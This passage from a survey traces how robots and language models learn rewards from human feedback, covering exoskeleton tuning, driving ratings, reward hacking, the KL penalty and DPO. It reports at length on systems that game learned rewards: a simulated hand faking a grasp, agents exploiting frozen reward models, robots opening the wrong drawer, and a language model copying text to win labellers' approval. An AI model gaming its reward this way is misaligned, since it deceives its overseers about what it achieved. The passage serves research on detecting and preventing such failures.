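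Comfort and effort are more closely linked when the wearer does part of the work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds of comparisons. Wearers then used about 15 per cent less energy than when they walked without assistance. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, by Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), 11 people used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton as they walked. On average, they settled on their favourite settings in about 11 minutes, and these cut their energy use by 16.6 per cent compared with wearing the device without assistance.

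The wearers' favourite settings in that study varied widely, with timings up to 22.5 per cent of a stride apart. Moving a single timing by as much as 8 per cent of a stride made no significant difference to the energy saved, so the wearers were probably also considering other things, such as comfort. They felt less in control of their own movements with their favourite setting than with no assistance, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Schäfer and colleagues didn't compare the favourite with other settings, so the drop may come from being assisted at all.

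A wearer's preferred exoskeleton settings also change with what she is doing. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, analysed preferences from nine healthy adults walking at different speeds and with different loads, and found that similar conditions tended to produce similar preferences. Their model therefore applies an answer given at one speed to nearby speeds too, but with less weight. After a wearer had tried only five settings per condition, the model's estimates for ankle assistance had a correlation of 0.72 with estimates based on all her data, compared with 0.64 when it learned each condition separately. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing answers made the estimates worse. The study used recorded data, so it hasn't yet shown that the method helps while someone is wearing the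 device.

### Rating a car's path

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, asked trained raters to judge possible paths through recorded situations, since passengers can't try two ways of avoiding a falling scooter and pick the more comfortable one. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult driving situations. For some of them, a rater picked three possible five-second paths, at least one of them good, and scored each out of 10. Raters deducted 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point each for needless braking and inefficiency. Needless braking and inefficiency together therefore lowered the score as much as one safety violation, although raters could deduct more when a path had several faults.

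A new driving model's path will rarely match any of the three exactly. The score therefore compares the car's predicted position with each rated path after 3 and 5 seconds:

score = rating × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

where m is the position error divided by the allowed error, taking whichever is worse of the sideways and lengthwise errors. At speeds above about 40 kilometres an hour, the allowed sideways error after 3 seconds is 1 metre. A car that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. The final score uses the best match at each time, averages the two results and raises anything below 4 to 4. As a result, a path that raters would score 1 for causing a crash gets the same 4 as one that is merely unlike any they rated.

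Such scores can also serve as a reward. Poutine, an entry in Waymo's public contest, trained on the raters' scores by reinforcement learning and scored 7.99. AutoVLA, whose reward was closeness to the path the car actually took, scored 7.56, and HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning, scored 7.74. These results don't show that Poutine drives better, because the three also differed in their training data and Poutine trained on the same measure used to rank it.

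Passenger comfort isn't one of the five things the raters judged, though the deduction for needless braking covers part of it. Xu and colleagues argue that comfort should come second in an emergency. That is reasonable for a dataset of emergencies, but training a car only on such ratings would do little to make ordinary journeys comfortable.

### Asking people or waiting for them to speak

Robots that learn while they work need feedback from people who are busy with other tasks. The DLR group tested whether the robot should ask for feedback or leave people to give it when they choose. In virtual reality, participants sorted objects by colour while a humanoid robot brought them crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt. Two other robots crossed its path, and it stopped whenever it came within a metre of another robot or the participant. Participants answered the question "Did the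 robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a pop-up. For 21 people, the pop-up appeared after every third crate that reached the belt. Another 23 opened it whenever they wanted. After a session of up to 15 minutes, all participants filled in questionnaires on perceived safety, workload and sense of control.

| | Prompted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
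| Share of answers that were positive | 93% | 78% |
| Odds of a thumbs-up for each extra unit of perceived safety | 1.07 times as high | 2.9 times as high |

Prompting produced more answers, but they were almost unrelated to how safe people later said they had felt. Among people who chose when to answer, those who had felt less safe gave a clearly larger share of thumbs-down answers. The last row comes from the group's statistical model, whose 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two conditions excludes zero but is wide. The group found no clear difference in workload or time per answer. Since prompted users gave nearly twice as many answers, they presumably spent more time on feedback overall.

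Nearly all the prompted answers were positive, and the design encouraged this. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot always stopped in time, so the distance was always technically "sufficient", however unpleasant it felt. The prompt also appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. A different question, or a prompt straight after a close pass, might have made prompted feedback much more informative.

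Because the experiment has only one questionnaire score per person, it shows that unprompted feedback helps to identify people who felt unsafe, but not which moments made them feel that way. To examine those moments, the group calculated how close the robot came to a collision in the five seconds before each answer. They suggest that unprompted feedback was more sensitive to danger, but the evidence is weak. The interval for the difference includes zero, and the estimates point in the opposite direction. When the robot came closer to the person, prompted users were slightly less likely to give a thumbs-up, while unprompted users were slightly more likely to give one.

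The participants came from the two sites of the DLR institute that ran the study, so they may be more used to robots than factory workers are. No robot learned from their answers, so the experiment can't show whether five informative answers would train a better policy than nine bland ones. The study also left out four people who had given no feedback. Such silence is a problem for any system that relies on people to volunteer feedback; Expert Intervention Learning, for instance, would count it as approval.

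A robot could collect both volunteered and requested feedback and interpret them differently, since an unprompted complaint probably means more than a "yes" to a pop-up. In Metz and colleagues' formal description of feedback, each judgement also depends on the state of the person giving it, including how tired they are.

### Whose satisfaction counts?

The person who gives feedback isn't always the person a robot disturbs. Suppose the user of the home robot likes her drink quickly, and the fastest route brushes past a visitor's chair. The user presses thumbs-up every day, while the visitor comes once a month, can't rate the robot, and may be too polite to complain. A reward model trained on the user's ratings learns to score brushing past the visitor highly, unless the user notices the visitor's discomfort and cares about it.

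The experiments on courtesy and comfort mostly avoid this conflict because each surveyed only one side. The exoskeleton studies asked only the wearer. In Wang's test with a real robot, all ten participants were pedestrians and none was waiting for a delivery, so a slower, more polite robot didn't inconvenience them. Pedestrians who hadn't been close to the robot gave all three policies similar, middling scores for comfort, which the researchers attributed to a lack of direct experience. Averaging everyone's ratings would have hidden much of the difference that the people closest to the robot noticed. The distant participants did agree with the closer ones about how natural the robot's movement was, apparently because its sudden stops were noisy.

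DLR asked participants to judge the robot's distance from "other actors", which included two other robots as well as the participants themselves. A thumbs-down could therefore mean that the robot was too close to the participant or too close to another robot, and the rating alone would give a reward model no way to distinguish the two.

Pooling labels from users and bystanders would favour whichever group gives more labels. A designer could instead set a separate limit on bystanders' discomfort and use the user's preferences to choose among behaviours within that limit. But the user and bystanders disagree about what is acceptable, so Lin and Brown's method can't recover the limit from their labels, and someone else has to set it.

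### Who adapts to whom?

People get used to robots, which can make it look as if the robot has improved. Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, had ten young, healthy people walk in an exoskeleton that moved their legs along a fixed pattern. One pattern was calculated from the wearer's age, build and walking speed, one was an average of many people's gaits, and one came from a randomly chosen person. Participants rated all three about equally, but found later trials significantly more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever pattern they used.

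The study had ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from personalisation. It also predicted each wearer's gait from her measurements instead of asking what she liked. Its result still matters for studies that do ask: if comfort ratings rise while an algorithm tunes an exoskeleton, the wearer may just be adapting. The blind test in the 2019 exoskeleton study helps rule this out, because its participants tried good and bad gaits in random order after the tuning had finished. Schäfer's participants had never worn an exoskeleton before, and chose their favourites within minutes. In earlier research that the group cites, people needed about 109 minutes of walking, over several days, before further practice stopped reducing their effort. A beginner's favourite may therefore not suit the same person a week later.

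*Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (Bıyık) describes one way to track such changes. The robot asks a series of questions in which each new situation follows from the person's previous choice, and learns how her preferences shift as she goes. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preference change also needs limits, because people form preferences partly through using a system, and even asking a question can influence the answer. In their view, designers should consider whether people would endorse the way a system is changing what they want.

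After a month of close passes by the robot carrying the hot drink, the user may stop flinching because she has learned that the brakes work, or because she has given up complaining. Her feedback could look the same in both cases. Asking her why would help, and so would occasionally offering her a wider route to see whether she prefers it.

Short experiments can't track how users' preferences change over time. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* compared manual control of a robot arm with a mode in which the arm does part of the task itself. Participants' choices depended on how well the arm worked and how they imagined it fitting into their lives. One participant expected to prefer the more automatic mode for jobs such as getting a guest a drink, once the novelty of steering the arm had worn off. The study recommends longer trials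 in people's homes, which could test such predictions.

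## What goes wrong when a learned reward is optimised?

Even if the person in the chair always gives honest and consistent feedback about the robot with the hot drink, the robot trains on a reward model's prediction of her judgement, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose the model correctly scores 99 of 100 ways to pass the chair but wrongly gives the last one the highest score. A robot that chooses at random will pass that way on one trip in a hundred, but a robot that has learned to choose the highest score will do so on every trip. This is an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the training reward but isn't what people wanted.

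A reward model also makes more mistakes as training moves the robot's behaviour away from that in the labelled clips. Training then reinforces whatever new behaviour the model overrates. High accuracy on held-out clips is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

Mistakes in a learned reward have three sources. The person giving feedback may be unable to see a fault in the behaviour, the label format may not let them express it, or the reward model may fail to learn what the labels express. More labels of the same kind can help only with the third.

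### What the person can't see

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model had correctly learned what the evaluators approved of, and more comparisons from the same camera would have taught it the same thing. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

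Some faults aren't visible on video. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because a person watching a clip can't see the forces. A real robot that learns only from judgements of video could wear out its motors without any evaluator noticing.

### What a comparison can't express

A comparison records which clip is better, but not by how much. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it is also trained on pairs with rewards in between. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the labels did not capture how much more collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface was worth than shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface, partly for this reason and partly because staying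 down gave it more time to shoot.

A label also can't show that a behaviour is good only as a step towards something else. The contractors in the same study preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Their labels created "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the approved movement without getting anywhere.

Comparisons also don't fix the reward's zero point, which matters when a task can end. Knox and colleagues tested how much harm this does when a system mistakes a learned advantage for a reward. Suppose the home robot loses 1 point a second until it delivers the drink, and a four-second loop brings it back to where it started. The true advantages over the loop add up to −4. Adding 1.5 to the advantage at every second changes none of the predicted choices, but the loop now earns −4 + 6 = 2 points. A robot that treats these advantages as rewards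 and maximises their total will circle forever and never deliver the drink. A robot that takes the action with the highest learned advantage is unaffected, because adding the same number to every action doesn't change which is highest.

Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks with synthetic labels. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total reward of the most rewarding loop predicted which way would do better. An agent that maximises reward avoids ending the task when that total is positive, and tries to end it when the total is negative, even in tasks that it should continue.

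To reduce the problem, the researchers include clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every later step. This moved the values of the best actions closer to zero, where the mistake is harmless, but not all the way. When the errors were small, the mistake helped, because agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

### What the model fails to learn

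Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the labels come from the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player loses most points, so the early clips probably contained much more information about losing than about winning.

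Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while labels were still coming in, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. One weakness was in the timing of rewards, because the models scored long stretches of play more accurately than short ones, which an agent can exploit in some games. When labelling continued, the annotator saw clips of the exploit and gave labels that corrected the model. The group found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily even with fresh labels.

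A reward model can work for the agent that trained alongside it and fail for another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using synthetic labels on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the agent practised between rounds of labelling. With more practice, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward model ran worse. After 8 million steps of practice, most of the labelled clips showed good running. The researchers suggest the reward model had learned too little about poor running to guide an untrained agent.

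*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes using feedback to correct flawed rewards for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in all three, but performance in glucose monitoring deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair.

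Even a very large set of labels may not be enough to identify the right reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 synthetic comparisons per task.

| Simulated task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
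| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon backwards instead of keeping it close to the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun, because fast rotation had been slightly more common in the high-reward parts of the training data.

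A policy can also fail because reinforcement learning didn't maximise the learned reward. To find out which had failed, Tien and colleagues compared the learned reward's scores for the failed policy and a good one. In the reaching task, the spinning arm scored 45.0 and the good policy 3.4, so the reward was at fault. In HalfCheetah, with the same number of labels, the good policy scored higher, which suggests that reinforcement learning failed instead.

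Three things made the learned rewards worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant measurements, such as joint angles, that the model received.
- **Labelling mistakes.** A simulated rater who got about 3 per cent of labels wrong produced a reward model that predicted new labels as well as a perfect rater's did, but a much worse policy. Ibarz's Atari agents mostly tolerated more noise than this.
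- **Missing inputs.** When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. Success fell from 97 to 4 per cent. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99 per cent of the time when it trained on the true reward.

A wrong reward doesn't always do harm. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found reward models that relied on cues likely to fail if the environment changed. But in one pair of grid tasks, policies trained on such a model earned almost the same reward as policies trained on the true one. An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right instead of learning to get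 the coin.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Recent work has found the same problem in general reward models for robots. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed the share of wrong-drawer failures. They then tested the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 attempts for each kind.

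| Policy on the real arm | Opened the requested drawer | Failed and opened another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer's corrected score | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A developer who checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer's accuracy would also have looked good, because it ranked successes above failures 85 per cent of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved little. It ranked successes above wrong-drawer runs only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

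Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the initial policy:

new probability of a run ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. At first, any outcome that scores above the average becomes more common. Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. If every run scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer runs from 14 to 23. The trained policies actually reached about 27 and 25 per cent.

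This suggests a check before training, in which a developer runs the initial policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and sees whether wrong-object runs score higher than the runs they could replace. The check was right in all nine of the group's studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. In a block-stacking task, it identified the one arrangement of three in which Robometer would reward stacking the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

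The corrected score in the table is Robometer's score for re-rendered images in which every object the instruction doesn't mention is back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer therefore earns no reward. This correction needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects.

Other pretrained models make cruder mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot was trained to assemble a nut using rewards from a vision-language model. Its reward kept rising, but it never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early. *RoboReward* describes similar errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel it should have been on, and 2 out of 5 to a run that successfully opened a drawer.

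### Searching for a high score

A robot can exploit a learned reward without further training. Some robots generate many possible actions at each moment and carry out the one a reward model scores highest. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested a planner that takes a plan from an imitation policy, generates 256 random variations of it and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Searching harder means putting more of the weight on the top plans. The planner used the exact simulator to predict movements, so any harm came from the reward.

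One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, without knowing the true scores. Excluding ties, 97.6 per cent of the labels agreed with the true ranking. Yet when hard search was run on the reward learned from these labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The imitation policy alone had opened it in all 10 of its runs, and very gentle search opened it in all 20. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search raised the true return on the drawer task from 899 to 948 but cut it from 977 to 319 on a plate-sliding task.

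Bakshi and Bose prove how much a planner can safely gain. If σ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the possible plans, then

guaranteed gain = predicted gain − σ × s

where s measures how far the planner moves from treating all plans equally. For a planner that spreads its weight over the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1).

Suppose the errors have a spread of 1 and the scores follow a bell curve with a spread of 2. The best of 256 plans will typically score about 5.6 above average, but s is about 16, so in the worst case the plan is actually 10.4 points worse than average. The best 64 plans score 2.5 above average as a group, but their s is 1.7, which leaves a guaranteed gain of 0.8. Choosing among the best 64 instead of taking the top plan therefore lowers the predicted reward but gives more protection against errors.

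Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found that choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate actions can also make a robot less safe. They scored safety and progress using a simulator with deliberate errors, not human feedback. Across 60 tasks, however, choosing from 75 actions instead of taking the first one still raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent. A perfect scorer would have raised it to 49.8 per cent.

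In the hardest human-safety tasks, however, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, increasing the number of actions from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82 to 70 per cent and raised violations from 10 to 18 per cent. The researchers chose this group because it showed the problem clearly. Rejecting every action with a predicted violation would not have solved the problem. In a separate test of that rule, the number of unsafe choices that the scorer had rated safe rose from 95 with 5 actions to 161 with 75.

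### Which remedies work?

The right remedy depends on the source of the mistake, and showing the rater clips of the suspicious behaviour helps to find it. If she approves of the behaviour, she may need a better view. If she rejects it and the retrained reward model still scores it highly, the problem is in the form of the label or in the model.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Limits |
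|---|---|---|---|
| A better view | The rater can't see the fault | White lines exposed the fake grasp | Someone has to notice the trick first |
| Several reward axes | One label mixes several concerns | Freeform Preference Learning did far better than overall preferences on the toast task | Omits any quality that nobody names |
| Fresh labels during training | The policy leaves the labelled data | Prevented lasting reward hacking in Atari | Didn't rescue Tien's robots |
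| Ensembles of reward models | One model gives a false high score in unfamiliar states | With five models, every new agent in a grid task matched or beat the original | Mixed results in Bakshi and Bose's planner |
| Staying near known behaviour | Optimisation seeks out errors | A calibrated planner kept 86–94% of the imitation policy's return on two tasks | Can also prevent real improvement |

Fresh labels have the strongest record. Bakshi and Bose also found that labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any other fix they tried. But in a test they describe as preliminary, Tien and colleagues added labelled runs from the latest policy 50 times, and the policies were still poor even though the reward models were accurate. Fresh labels also depend on the rater, so they would not have exposed the fake grasp.

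In McKinney and colleagues' grid task, single reward models gave falsely high scores to places the original agent had rarely visited. The models in an ensemble tend to make different errors in such places, so averaging their scores lowers the false peaks. Averaging can't correct an error that all the models share. For example, if the spoon approaches from the front in every feeding clip, five models can all learn to give high scores to a spoon behind the head.

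Attempts to keep a policy near known behaviour have had very uneven results. Tien and colleagues trained a network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracted a penalty for it from the reward, but performance got worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit that network too. Khattar's group chose at random among high-scoring actions instead of always taking the top one, which raised safe completion by roughly 1 to 4 percentage points. Bakshi and Bose's planner estimates the reward model's errors from 100 ranked pairs of its own plans and limits its search accordingly. This was the safest fix they tested, but on the drawer and plate tasks the robot would have done better without any search. In their experiments a program ranked the pairs by true return. A person ranking them could pass on her own blind spots, which the method can't detect.

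Separate scores help only if the system combines them well. Khattar and colleagues adjusted the weights on safety and progress to suit each kind of simulator error. In the human-safety tasks, the adjusted weights and less greedy selection together raised safe completion with 75 actions from 70 to 86 per cent. But when the simulated arm responded too weakly, the adjusted weights made both safety and completion worse across the other tasks. Freeform Preference Learning is further protected because its policy imitates recorded attempts and doesn't search for the highest possible score. Its results therefore don't show how well separate scores would work under stronger optimisation.

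## What did language-model training take from robots and games?

Efforts to keep robots close to known behaviour had uneven results, but a penalty for drifting from it became a standard part of training language models. A language model is a network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, published three papers that applied his method to language models. The last, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), traces the method to simulated robots and Atari games.

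Language-model training took the comparison-based reward model almost unchanged from robots and games. But researchers started with a pretrained model instead of an untrained one, gave one reward for a whole answer, and added a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

### Starting from a model that can already write

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) began with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. Labellers read the opening of a passage and picked the happiest of four continuations or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 choices per task, the model produced text that labellers preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description.

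Christiano's agents started with no skills, so they had to learn the whole task during training. GPT-2 could already write, so the labels only had to show which kind of writing people wanted. Ibarz's group had similarly given Atari agents some skill first, by training them to copy a game tester before they learned from comparisons.

The reward model also started from GPT-2, because scoring text requires understanding it. The researchers tried using one network as both reward model and policy, but it overfitted. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model, while the policy trained on 2 million pieces of text.

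Ziegler's group first asked labellers to rate text from 1 to 10. The ratings drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing text, much as trainers of the virtual dog had judged the same run differently depending on what came before. The group therefore switched to asking labellers to choose among texts.

Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 labels the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check. Like the robot that only appeared to grasp an object, the model had learned what the evaluators approved of rather than what the researchers wanted.

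Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore worked more closely with the labellers. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions and collected the labels in large batches, which made quality easier to check. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, which had only imitated human summaries, 43 per cent of the time. Part of the gain came from longer summaries.

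Ouyang's group extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

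| | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Untrained | Pretrained on web text | Pretrained, then imitated human summaries | Pretrained, then imitated contractors' answers |
| What people judged | Two short clips | Four texts | Two summaries | Four to nine answers |
| When people gave labels | Throughout training | Before or throughout training | In batches | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
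| Penalty for drifting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### One answer, one reward

Stiennon's model chose one token at a time but received a single, undiscounted reward when the summary was complete. Ouyang and colleagues describe their version as a bandit, in which each episode ends after the model receives a prompt, gives an answer and gets a reward.

This removes several difficulties that robots and games pose. Both answers respond to the same prompt, whereas Christiano's group couldn't assume that two clips started from the same state. The reward's lack of a fixed zero point also stops mattering. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The model can't fail like the home robot that circled forever instead of delivering the drink,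 because it can collect the extra reward only once.

The dispute over whether people judge by summed reward or by regret also no longer matters, because both theories predict the same choice between two answers to a prompt. An answer's regret is the best possible reward for that prompt minus the answer's own reward, and the best possible reward is the same for both answers.

But Hejna and colleagues object that a conversation isn't a single step. A clarifying question may look like a poor answer and still lead to a better conversation, much like taking a stack apart in the Playhouse.

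### The penalty for drifting

All three OpenAI papers train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the original model. E is the average over prompts and the answers of the model being trained. The logarithm is positive when training has made an answer more likely, and its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

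If training raises an answer's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the logarithm of the ratio is ln 100, or about 4.6. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46, which reduces a reward of 2 to 1.54. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 2.3, which reduces the same reward to −0.3.

The best policy under this objective makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), the same formula Luo's group used for the drawer-opening robot. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get a tea stain out of a carpet, and the original model gives one of three answers.

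| Answer | Reward | Original model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot it with cold water | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Blot it, then use a little detergent | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5% | 0% |
| The same advice, padded to a full page | 2 | 10% | 34% | 95% | 100% |

In this example, the reward model overrates length, a bias Stiennon and colleagues found in their own reward model. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit this bias but doesn't correct it.

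Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the answers varied and to keep the policy close to text that the reward model can judge. In the style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the writing coherent, because labellers judged only the style. Without the penalty, a model trained on an automatic sentiment score wrote nonsense, including "easily easily easily".

A bug in the same project showed that fluent text can still be harmful. The bug reversed the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

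Ziegler's group took the penalty from earlier work on generating music and dialogue, not from Christiano's experiments, and Hejna and colleagues note that offline reinforcement learning uses the same objective. Rafailov's group credits the formula for the best policy to several earlier papers, including a 2007 paper on robot control by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior belief, the reward as the evidence, and the trained model as the updated belief. Without the penalty, training would favour only the highest-scoring answers, as in the last column of the table.

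In some runs, Ziegler's group adjusted β to hold the divergence at a target. It rose by up to 2 per cent per update when the model had drifted too far and fell when the model was too close, much like the Lagrange multiplier in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Ouyang's group added another term to the objective:

c · E[log π(z)]

where z is text from the original training data and c sets the term's weight. It rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Without it, InstructGPT had become worse than GPT-3 at some reading and translation tests.

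The penalty has to be strong enough. Stiennon's group trained policies with progressively weaker penalties. As the penalty weakened, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. With the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The researchers note similar behaviour in reward functions learned for robots.

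### Direct preference optimisation

The OpenAI papers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI introduced in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO requires a separate reward model and new answers from the language model throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train the model without either.

They rearranged the formula for the best policy to give the reward:

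r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it for a real language model, because there are far too many answers. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

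In the β = 1 column of the carpet example, the padded answer became 3.43 times as likely as before, and the detergent answer 1.26 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 3.43 / 1.26 is 1, which equals the gap between their rewards, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the padded answer is σ(1), or 73 per cent. The change in the model's probabilities therefore serves as the reward model.

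Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits these probabilities to the labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. Training on each label makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger updates when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In experiments without that weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, compared machine-written summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. It chose DPO's summaries 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers left open how DPO behaves when training goes too far.

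Wilson's group had already learned policies directly from comparisons in 2012, in simple control tasks. After DPO, robotics borrowed from language models in turn. Contrastive Preference Learning, which extends DPO's approach to sequences of actions, appeared five months later and shares two authors with the DPO paper, Rafailov and Chelsea Finn. Its robot-arm policies were trained like a chatbot, first by imitating recorded behaviour and then by learning from comparisons. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on that method to train policies from recorded data under safety limits.

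### Separate labels for help and harm

A single preference label becomes ambiguous when someone asks for help with a crime, because the most helpful answer is also the most harmful, and a refusal is safe but useless. Ouyang's group told labellers to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and left resolving the conflict to later work.

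Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, addressed it with a method from constrained control:

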